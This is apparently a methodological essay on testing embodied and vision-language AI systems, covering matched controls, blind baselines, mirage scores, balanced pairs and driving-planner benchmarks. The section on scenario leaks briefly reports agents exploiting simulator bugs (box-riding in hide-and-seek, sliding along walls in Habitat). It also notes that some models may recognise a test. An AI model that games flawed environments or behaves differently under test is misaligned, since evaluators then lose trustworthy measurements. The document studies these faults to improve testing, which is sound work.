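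The three conditions in the Maze Test differ only in the number of solved examples, so they don't show whether a model has trouble with the map or with first-person directions. A simple control would be to give the same mazes and ask for the route as a list of squares. A model that answers "8, 7, 2, 1" correctly but gets the turns wrong has trouble with first-person directions, while a model that fails at both has trouble with the map.

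Pimenta and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no real embodiment, uses few modalities and simplifies complex processes. They also warn readers not to treat a good score as a sign of sentience. The same caution should apply to their conclusion that the results confirm the models lack a persistent self-model, because a low score on these mazes has too many other possible causes.

### Still images

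A still image restores the perception stage, at least for one moment from one viewpoint. The visual search experiments with GPT-4o used this format. The tester can move a single object and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Tests on still images or recorded video are usually open-loop, meaning the tester compares the system's outputs with recorded or prescribed behaviour and the outputs don't affect what comes next, so a model that misjudges the mug's position doesn't have to respond to a failed grasp.

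A model can score differently on a task when text replaces the images. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 interactive tasks for vision-language models, with a second version of four puzzles that uses ASCII characters instead of pictures. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the text on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the remaining two.

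On one puzzle, an equation made of matchsticks, every model did substantially better with the picture than with the text version, the reverse of the usual order. This was probably because the ASCII digits were irregular and hard to read. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's performance on text is an upper limit on what it could do with images, and needs to use images to test a claim about them.

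### Closed-loop simulators

In closed-loop testing, the system's actions change the input it receives next, so acting on a mistaken belief has consequences that the system may or may not notice. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system notices them, using 108 household tasks of 12 types in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms.

At each turn the model receives the instruction, images from before and after its last action, a list of its past actions marked as successes or failures, and its own previous plan. It then writes a complete plan for the rest of the task. The software carries out only the first step, takes new images and prompts the model for another complete plan. This design is meant to stop an agent from scripting everything at the start, according to Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement.

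Suppose the instruction is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and store it. The model plans to put the mug in the coffee machine, but the next image shows that the mug is dirty, so the model has to wash it first. Another image shows other things in the sink, which the model has to clear out before washing the mug. If the mug were clean and the sink empty, the same instruction would require neither of these extra steps.

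Executing one step at a time gives the model a new observation each time, but doesn't force the model to use it. The model also gets its old plan back and could copy the next line. Varying the tasks penalizes copying, because no single script fits both the clean mug and the dirty one.

Tupini and colleagues ran the tasks with and without images. In another condition, they withheld the images but explained each failure in words, for example that the mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. The table shows median success rates for seven of their nine models.

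| Model | With images | Without images | Without images, failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% | not run |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% | not run |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.4% | 7.9% | 16.9% |

For all but the weakest models, images more than doubled the success rate, which is good evidence that these models used the images. But Claude Opus 4.5 still completed over a third of the tasks without them. The prompt helps explain this, since it lists the objects in the scene and the rules of the simulated world. An agent that washes every dish doesn't need to know which ones were dirty, as long as it stays within the step limit, which is at least one and a half times the length of a known solution.

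The simulator also does much of the work for the agent. A single "find" command puts the agent in front of an object. The simulator chooses a drawer large enough for whatever the agent is holding, and tries another cabinet if the first is full. The researchers also made the pictures easier to read. They moved slices of bread apart, removed the pepper shaker because it looked like the salt shaker, and drew a translucent hand around anything the agent held. Without the hand, the score of one model, GLM-4.6V, fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. AsgardBench therefore supports claims about how well a model revises a plan using fairly clear pictures. It gives no evidence that the agent could find its way to the sink or keep hold of a wet mug, a limit that Tupini and colleagues state.

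Two of their precautions are worth copying. Before accepting a task, they had a scripted solver with perfect knowledge of the scene complete it, so that no model could fail because the task was impossible. They also ran most models several times, since scores varied noticeably even at the setting that should make a model's output least random. Because of budget limits, they ran GPT-5.2 only once and skipped several conditions for the most expensive models. Small changes in score therefore deserve little weight. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for instance, rose from 72.5% to 78.7% when the researchers withheld the earlier of the two images, a difference of about seven tasks.

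While AsgardBench bases its scenarios on chores, the Animal-AI Environment bases them on experiments with animals. The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics used an early version of it, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes the current one. The agent is a ball one unit wide in a fenced arena 40 units square. Rewarding objects replace food, and punishing ones replace electric shocks. Researchers recreate an animal experiment by adding walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes or buttons.

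Object permanence is the ability to keep track of something out of sight. In the classic experiment, a researcher hides a reward in a cup and the subject has to find it. Psychologists have run versions of it with infants, several primates and four species of parrot. In the simulator version, the agent can't move until a green reward has dropped behind a blue wall. A policy that only heads for visible green then has nothing to follow, but an agent that stored what it saw can go to the right place. The task therefore tests memory, which the mug robot's one delivery did not.

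The environment comes with a testbed of 900 tasks that test abilities such as spatial reasoning, working memory and tool use, and researchers have built over 12,000 more on object permanence alone. People can play the same tasks with a keyboard, so testers can compare an AI system's performance with that of humans and check that the instructions and controls make sense. The environment also runs without expensive hardware.

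An episode's reward starts at zero and falls by 1/t at every step, where t is the time limit, so an agent that finds nothing ends at −1. If the hidden object is worth 1, an agent that reaches it halfway through scores 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.6, that agent would fail even though it remembered where the object was. A tester who cares about memory and not speed can turn the time penalty off. Using an animal task also doesn't provide a settled explanation of the behaviour, because, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, psychologists still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

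### Physical trials, and what better observations do to success

A physical trial exposes the system to real light, friction and motor error, but it takes much longer than a simulated one. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation agents in a laboratory room and in a simulated copy made from a 3D scan. The 405 runs on the robot took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in all, with a person watching for safety, while the simulator needed less than a minute.

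Even in a physical trial, the system being tested may not carry out every step from sensing to action. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether each agent stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal, but position estimates from the robot's wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres. They mounted a laser scanner, which reduced the error to 7 centimetres, and used its readings both to score the runs and to tell the agent where it was. The agents still had to avoid obstacles, but they didn't have to work out their position from the camera.

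In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a case in which an agent with better observations did not succeed more often. A robot arm had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, each of which may block the others. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, up to 20 times per trial. The researchers gave it colour images, colour images with depth, or an exact written statement of each part's position, and ran ten trials of each kind.

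The model solved 80% of the trials in all three conditions, but it reached that mark after 11 moves with colour images and 15 with the exact state. It was faster with colour images even though it misread the result of its moves in about 22% of steps, compared with 5% with the exact state. The exact state contained enough information, since a search rule modelled on human behaviour solved every trial with it. Ten trials per condition are too few to firmly establish a difference of four moves, so Zenkri and Brock tested the idea directly.

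In a simulated lockbox without images, GPT-4o received a written description of the state. In a chosen share of steps, the description reported the opposite of the actual result of the model's last move. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials with no false reports and roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as many, when 40% of reports were false. Above 40%, the success rate fell again.

The likely reason is that a false report can stop the model from repeating itself. When a part does not move, an accurate report shows no change, and the model tends to try the same sequence again. A false report gives it different input. Zenkri and Brock counted as a loop any sequence of at least three moves that recurred within a trial. Without false reports, about 80% of trials contained loops. The share was lowest at the 40% noise level, and success was lower where loops were more common (r = −0.69).

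An agent's success depends on what it perceives and how it uses that information. An error in one can offset a weakness in the other, so better perception doesn't always bring more success. If a tester fits a better camera and the success rate falls, that doesn't show that the agent ignores its camera. A higher success rate after a change of camera doesn't prove that the agent sees better, either.

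The remedy is to score perception separately, as Zenkri and Brock did when they had o1 describe its observation at each step. A further control would keep the observations exact and have the agent occasionally move at random. If that helped as much as the false reports, the benefit would have come from variety in the agent's behaviour. Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that their evidence has limits. They used older models from one company and a single lockbox layout, and because the simulation used a different model from the robot, it offers only a plausible mechanism for the robot's results.

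### How a scenario gives its answer away

Any of these formats can contain a leak, a flaw in the scenario that opens a shortcut. Some leaks are in the wording. The Maze Test's prompt includes instructions to visualise the maze mentally and to describe the path as if walking it. A first-person answer therefore shows that the model followed instructions, but is little evidence that it would adopt a perspective by itself. AsgardBench's prompt includes a warning not to follow the old plan blindly, with the example of an object that the model assumed was clean but that looks dirty. Its scores therefore show how well models revise a plan when told to check it. A tester can find out whether they would check unprompted by deleting the warning and running the tasks again.

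Invitations to role-play have a similar effect. The Maze Test opens by telling the model that it is an expert maze navigator. Pimenta and colleagues considered this instruction part of a prompt design that gave consistent results, and it may be harmless if the test only scores route-finding. It matters more if the tester plans to use the model's descriptions of itself as evidence. A prompt that begins "You are a watchful robot that always looks before it moves" encourages the model to write about looking, whether or not it looks. An obviously artificial set-up can cause a different problem, because some models may identify it as a test.

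Object names can also give away what the model is supposed to see. If the simulator's list includes an item called "dirty_mug" or "target_box", the model doesn't need the picture. AsgardBench reduces this problem by calling the mug "Mug" whether it is clean or dirty, but the model can still learn from the list what is in the room. A tester can use neutral labels such as "item 4", or add names of things that are absent from the scene.

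Messages about whether an action succeeded are a subtler leak because they act as an extra sensor. Without images, Kimi-K2.5 solved 14.2% of AsgardBench tasks when it received no feedback, 21.9% when it was told whether each action had succeeded, and 41.4% when the simulator explained each failure. Qwen3-VL did better with explained failures and no images (38.3%) than with images and simple feedback (32.4%). In VisGym, all four models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on average when the researchers removed written feedback. Some feedback is legitimate, since a real gripper can detect whether it has closed on something, so a fair rule is to pass on only what the robot's own sensors would detect.

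If the layout never changes, a system can memorise the right actions even when no text reveals them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks, largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and movements.

Faults in the simulator are the hardest leaks to foresee, because the system may find them before the tester does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with blocks, ramps and walls. The seekers eventually learned to get past the hiders' forts by riding on top of boxes, a move the physics should not have allowed. The researchers had already fixed an earlier bug, but the agents kept finding new ones.

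Kadian and colleagues found a less conspicuous fault in Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. When an agent drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface instead of stopping. This makes control smoother for human players, and many simulators and game engines do the same. Agents trained by trial and error learned to use it as a shortcut. The fault also distorted the standard measure of efficiency, which is success weighted by path length:

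SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

For each run i of N, S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the agent's route. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner counted as if the agent had gone through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact, so agents that relied on sliding failed badly.

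Kadian and colleagues correlated nine agents' success rates in the simulator with their success rates on the robot. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation was only 0.18, as nearly all the agents had near-perfect success rates in simulation but their success on the robot varied widely. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

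Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, report that researchers now agree sliding should be off, and that most of the published code they examined turns it off. But Habitat still has it on by default. A method called FGPrompt left it on and reported 92% success at finding the place shown in a photograph, close to the 94% for DEBiT, a larger system with special pre-training.

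Monaci and colleagues trained versions of both designs under identical conditions. With sliding on, which is the default, FGPrompt reached 83.6% and DEBiT 90.5%. With sliding off, they reached 31.7% and 81.7%, so the gap between them grew from about 7 points to 50. Some of the drop reflects a harder task, since an agent that can't slide often gets stuck against a wall, but DEBiT faced the same difficulty and lost only about nine points.

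Others have applied Kadian's measure to robot hands and arms. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared scores on four real tasks with scores from a general simulated benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. With simulations built to match the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895. A tester who can do only a few physical runs should therefore divide them among several systems and check that the simulator ranks those systems in the same order as the physical runs do.

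### A template for one scenario and its control

A matched control repeats a scenario with one change, chosen so that the predicted result differs depending on whether the claim or a rival explanation is true. The example below tests the claim that a robot decides whether to wash a mug based on how the mug looks in its camera image.

| | Scenario | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the mug away. Dirty dishes need washing first." | The same |
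| Scene | A coffee-stained mug on the counter | The same mug in the same place, clean |
| Input to the system | Camera images, the label "item 4", no messages about success | The same |
| Done by the simulator | Driving and gripping | The same |
| Prediction if the claim is true | Takes the mug to the sink | Takes the mug to the cabinet |
| Prediction if it always washes | Sink | Sink |
| Prediction if it never washes | Cabinet | Cabinet |
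| Measure | The first place to which it carries the mug | The same |

The tester should count a pair as passed only if the robot gets both halves right. A robot that always washes would score 50% on single scenarios but zero on pairs. One that chose at random would pass a quarter of the pairs on average, and would pass eight or more out of ten in only about one in 2,400 runs of the test.

Those ten pairs should vary in the mug's position, the shape of the stain and the lighting, but the two halves of each pair should differ only in the stain. To check this, someone should compare everything the system receives in the two halves, including file names and object properties, before the scored runs. A scripted solver should also complete both halves beforehand.

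The tester can use the same form for other claims by changing a different row. *APT* (2026), a paper on robot instruction-following, describes two changes from LIBERO-PRO that fit this form well. One swaps the objects' starting positions and keeps the instruction. The other changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene.

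## Checking that the sensory input drives the action

The matched control is a demanding test of whether the camera matters, because its two halves differ only in whether the mugs are stained or clean. Three cruder controls are easier to run and worth running first. The table lists all four, from weakest to strongest, as applied to the mug robot.

| Control | What the tester does | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
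|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the input | Sends no camera images | How often the robot succeeds without seeing (the blind baseline) | Whether the robot used the images when it had them |
| Replace it with noise | Sends random pixels or black frames of the usual size | Whether success needs the content of the images | Whether a lower score comes from missing information or from a confusing picture |
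| Swap the scene | Sends images of another kitchen, where the mug stands elsewhere | Whether the action follows the picture, even a false one | Which part of the picture it follows |
| Change one feature | Moves the mug or adds a stain, and nothing else | Whether that feature changes the action in the right way | What happens between the image and the action |

Removing a robot's camera images or adding noise to them can only show how much its score changes. Replacing them with images that show the mug somewhere else allows a more specific prediction, because a robot that relies on its camera should reach for where the mug appears in those images.

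The swapped scene has to resemble the original. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question in turn with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. A model can tell a street scene from an X-ray without examining either closely, so the wrong X-ray is the harder test. Answers to it are also harder to score, because a wrong image may contain what the question asks about. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 answers to wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 answers to black images.

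### Questions answered without their images

Vision-language models can do surprisingly well on visual questions without receiving the picture. *Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), began with 200 questions about images that did not exist, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, bird photographs and floor plans. The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did this more than 60% of the time on average, according to a GPT-5 judge. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate it had not been shown. When asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a routine instruction in such tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for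 most of them.

An answer that a model confidently invents may still be wrong, so the researchers also measured accuracy. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general, first with the images or video frames and then with the same prompts alone. Without the visual input, each model kept 70–80% of its accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

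The text of a question can give away the answer in several ways. Some diagnoses are far more common than others, some wrong options are implausible, and public test questions end up in training data. Benchmark writers, including the language models that now draft many questions, also repeat patterns that a model can learn. When the researchers named the benchmark in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both benchmarks they tried.

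To test how well a model could score by relying on such habits, Asadi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that accepts only text. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On the held-out test, the fine-tuned model outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than the radiologists on average.

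The model had been trained on 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA words its questions and distributes its answers. Its score measures how well the answers can be predicted from the wording, and doesn't show that the model knows more radiology than radiologists do. Another model has to beat that score before its own ReXVQA score can be used as evidence that it can read X-rays.

### Calculating and reading the mirage score

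Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

In an invented test of 100 questions, a model answers 80 correctly with the images and 60 without them. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. If each question has four options, however, someone who picked at random would get about 25 right. Subtracting chance from both figures gives

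(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 ≈ 64%

The correction can be larger on real data. The next table applies it to MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 four-option questions on academic subjects, using the accuracies and counts that Asadi and colleagues published.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
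| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Chance guessing also affects one of the study's main claims, that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, this holds before correcting for chance (47.9 points against 28.1) but not after (22.9 against 28.1). The published counts for Gemini 3 Pro on two medical benchmarks don't fit the claim even without the correction. On MedXpertQA-MM, for instance, the model answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. These counts may come from a separate run, but either way the claim is less general than it sounds.

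The score also compares only totals, so it can hide questions that the model got right without images but wrong with them. In the invented test, the model answered 60 questions correctly without images and 80 with them, but it may have answered as few as 40 correctly both times. The images would then have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 20. A tester should therefore record the result for each question.

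A high score without images shows that the questions can be answered without them, but the model may still use the images when it has them. Anyone can guess the answer to "What colour is the banana in this photograph?" without the photograph, but most people would still look. To find out whether a model uses the image, the tester has to show it something it wouldn't guess, such as a green banana. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. The same ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 on AsgardBench's household tasks is 47%, which likewise measures how much of the work the model could do without images.

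Test builders can remove the questions that models are able to answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set of microscopy questions to 15.4% on those that remained, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

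This filter discards good questions along with bad ones. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right by luck on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random choice among five options on the remaining microscopy questions. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

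### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers have often told a model that the image is missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in five.

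The researchers think that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question reveals. Without that instruction, they think, it behaves as it would with an image and draws on associations between the question's wording and the answer that it would never cite as reasons. They inferred this from the scores and say it needs to be tested by examining the model's internals, for example with probes that detect when it is answering without an image. The comparison used only one model, and the extra instruction also asked for a written reason, which may also have affected the answers.

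A blind baseline should estimate how much the tested system could have achieved without its sensors, so the blind run needs exactly the same prompt as the sighted run, with only the images removed. If the tester also tries a version with an instruction to guess, the higher of the two scores is the safer baseline. Where training questions exist, fine-tuning a text-only model on them gives an even stronger baseline. Testers should count refusals separately, because a refusal scores zero even if the question's text reveals the answer. For the mug robot, the tester would blank the camera feed, leave the instruction and joint readings unchanged, and not tell the robot that the camera had failed.

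### Later models

Newer models still answer when the picture is missing or wrong. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 vision-language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on questions with the four kinds of image described above. They report mirage rates, the share of all questions that a model answered despite a blank or wrong image, between 57.3% and 75.0%. A quarter of the questions had the right image, so 75% is the highest rate possible. A model with that rate answered every question whose image was blank or wrong, and the best model still answered about 76% of them.

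These rates measure willingness to answer, not accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues tested accuracy in ten domains, from X-rays to documents and video, and found that at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. The image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain, so a tester can't assume that a blind baseline for one kind of question applies to another.

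In one recent test, the models were not very good at the task, but the same controls showed that their successes depended on the image. *EgoPathBench* (2026) had models choose waypoints for a route from a first-person view, with 50 questions for each of three tasks. On the simplest task, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 30% of the questions with the full input, on none with text alone, and on 10% when the waypoint markers did not match the image. Under the same two conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28% to 0% and 4%, and Qwen 3.6 from 16% to 0% and 2%. On the two harder tasks, nearly every score was zero even with the full input, so there were too few successes for the controls to show whether the models used the image.

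### Balanced pairs

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the image when the question nearly settles the answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly higher than the best model of all, with a difference of

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about answer A given only question Q, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing image V. In a hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions, the image always determines the answer, but "yes" is right 95% of the time. Ignoring the image then loses 0.29 bits of information per question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for each question, the loss is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

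Balanced pairs apply this idea to testing. The tester asks the same question in two scenes where the answers differ, so the question alone can't determine the answer. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for embodied question answering, in which an agent explores an environment to find an answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) had shown that models given only the questions could exploit the first large dataset for this task, partly because almost every test question also appeared in the training set. In a later test on that dataset, vision added just 1.8 percentage points to one model's accuracy.

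Some designers had tried to solve the problem by making each answer equally common across the whole dataset. To explain why this fails, Shelton and colleagues describe a dataset whose scenes always contain dogs and never cats. Half the questions ask about dogs and half about cats, so "yes" and "no" are equally common, but a model can still answer every question from the wording alone.

Their own dataset has 424 combinations of question and scene, set in the video game Minecraft. One question asks whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest, and the answer is yes in one village and no in another. A blind model receives the same text both times. If it answers "yes" with probability r, it gets r + (1 − r) = 1 of the two answers right on average, whatever the value of r.

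GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images, almost exactly chance, and 82.7% with screenshots, so vision added 32 points. The screenshots came from human players who had already walked to the right places, so the result supports a claim about perception but not about exploring. People needed about 279 actions per question on average, which suggests that finding the right view is a large part of the task.

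If a pair counted only when both answers were right, as with the stained and clean mugs, GPT-4o's 82.7% would become between 65% and 83% of pairs, depending on how often it got both answers in a pair wrong.

Balanced pairs rule out a system that ignores the picture, but a system can still pass both halves by relying on the wrong feature of it. Two Minecraft villages differ in many ways besides their cobwebs. If cobwebs tended to appear in the darker villages, a model could answer from the picture's brightness. The strongest control prevents this by using the same village twice and deleting only the cobwebs from one copy.

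### Planners that drive without looking

A driving system's blind input, the car's own motion, is more informative than the wording of a question. A car moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second will probably be about 30 metres further on in three seconds, whatever its cameras show. For several years, researchers compared driving planners mainly on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. In this open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and the tester measures its distance from the path the human driver took, known as L2 error.

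Zhai, Feng and colleagues built a planner without cameras, called AD-MLP, for *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison, and 1.03 metres for UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner. AD-MLP planned slightly more collisions than VAD (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819.

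The command revealed part of the answer because the researchers followed the usual practice of setting it to "left" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres.

The best-known reply is *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). They removed AD-MLP's record of past positions because it came from a human driver and not from the planner itself, and called the result Ego-MLP. They also measured how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, and tested VAD with altered inputs.

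| Planner and input | Average L2 error | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD, black cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| VAD, cameras and half the true speed | 3.19 m | 2.8% |
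| VAD version without own motion | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

With black images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its planned path was only 9 centimetres less accurate. Giving it a false speed had a far larger effect. A planner should respond to speed, which largely determines where a car will be in three seconds, but it is worrying that the cameras contributed so little beyond that.

Li and colleagues answered the question in their title with "yes and no". In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the car drives straight on, so its own motion is nearly enough to predict its path, and L2 error does not penalise a path for leaving the road. Cameras mattered more on the road-edge measure, where UniAD clearly beat Ego-MLP. Perception also helped in turns. When the researchers trained a simple camera-based planner to map the road as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turning scenes but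 rose from 0.40% to 0.91% in straight ones. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so the average hid the benefit. Zhai and colleagues also blamed the test for their own planner's success, and called the planner an impractical toy.

### What closed-loop tests changed

In a closed-loop test, a planner that doesn't see a parked lorry drives into it. Researchers already knew that open-loop scores were poor predictors of results in such tests. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites a correlation of only 0.39 between squared error on recorded driving and success when the model controls the car.

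As expected, the blind planner AD-MLP failed in the closed-loop test of *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic in a simulator. It successfully completed 1% of the routes, while UniAD completed 47%. But AD-MLP also did worse in the benchmark's open-loop test, with an error of 8.36 metres compared with 1.08 for UniAD. More varied driving was therefore enough to expose the blind planner, even without the closed loop. The researchers conclude that open-loop testing still has some value and that nuScenes was too simple.

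Even when a planner without cameras fails, a planner with cameras may not be using them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a vision-language driving model whose planning scores hardly changed, in open-loop or closed-loop tests, when the researchers cropped its images and added noise, or replaced them with a contradictory scene. Closed-loop scores therefore need the same input controls as other success rates.

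*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies these controls to one driving VLA, Impromptu-VLA, in both kinds of test. A higher safety score is better.

| Images | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
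| None | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Very low resolution (reduced by 90%) | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

He et al. conclude that vision matters more in closed-loop driving, since removing the images lowered the safety score by 14.6% but raised the open-loop error by only 7.1%. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the model hit something in over three quarters of the scenarios with its cameras working normally, so its safety score had little room to fall. Scrambling the model's visual features in large blocks raised its score by 8%, which the researchers suggest may reflect more cautious driving. Since scrambling can raise the score, a 5% drop under noise is hard to interpret.

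Tests that use damaged images can overstate how much a model gains from clear ones. In the low-resolution test, the model did worse with a blurred picture than with no picture at all, so lost information can't explain the whole drop. The blur itself must have hurt the model's performance. A tester who compared clear images only with blurred ones would have counted this extra harm as part of the benefit of clear images.

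The scoring software can also hide a dependence on the cameras or create the appearance of one. Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes, multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that researchers use two versions of this score. The first multiplies by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, and the second reports speed separately. A car that finished a route with two low-speed infractions and no others would get 49 points under the first version and 100 under the second.

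*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports two further problems with Bench2Drive. Its comfort score rewards cars for standing still, and across eight models it correlated at 0.97 with the time they spent stationary. The default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. A car steered this way follows the road whether or not the model uses its cameras, so a tester needs to record the model's own steering as well as what the controller sends to the wheels.

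### Changing only the obstacle

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the strongest control to Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that produces a written explanation along with a path. It compared pairs of simulated scenes with the same road, speed and recent motion, where only one scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it, and 65.0% did at a second set of sites. A classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activations whether the obstacle was there, so the image had reached the model.

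An open-loop plan might not matter if the model corrected itself as it came closer. The researchers therefore let the model drive in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, with and without a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. The car had a frontal collision in 6 of 24 scenes without the vehicle and in 19 with it, although gentle braking would have stopped the car in time.

Inserting a vehicle may make a picture look unnatural, so a second test used a car that was already in the recording. In one version the car ahead drove on, as it had in reality, and in the other it stopped. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It hit the car in 13 of them, but never touched it in the versions where the car drove on.

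The model slowed by about 2 metres per second in response to the stopped car, but it still crashed in more than half the scenes. A score for whether the camera affected the action would have counted this as a success. Testers who change one feature of the input should therefore specify how large the response has to be, as they did for the cart by setting a stopping distance.

Cercola and colleagues also removed one input at a time in ordinary driving and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the record of the car's own motion shifted the path forwards or backwards roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had much more relative influence on shifts to the left or right. Because the cameras' influence differs by direction, a single figure for how much the model depends on them would average over this difference, and testing only whether the car follows a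 bend wouldn't show whether it would brake for an obstacle.

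## Checking that the goal drives the action

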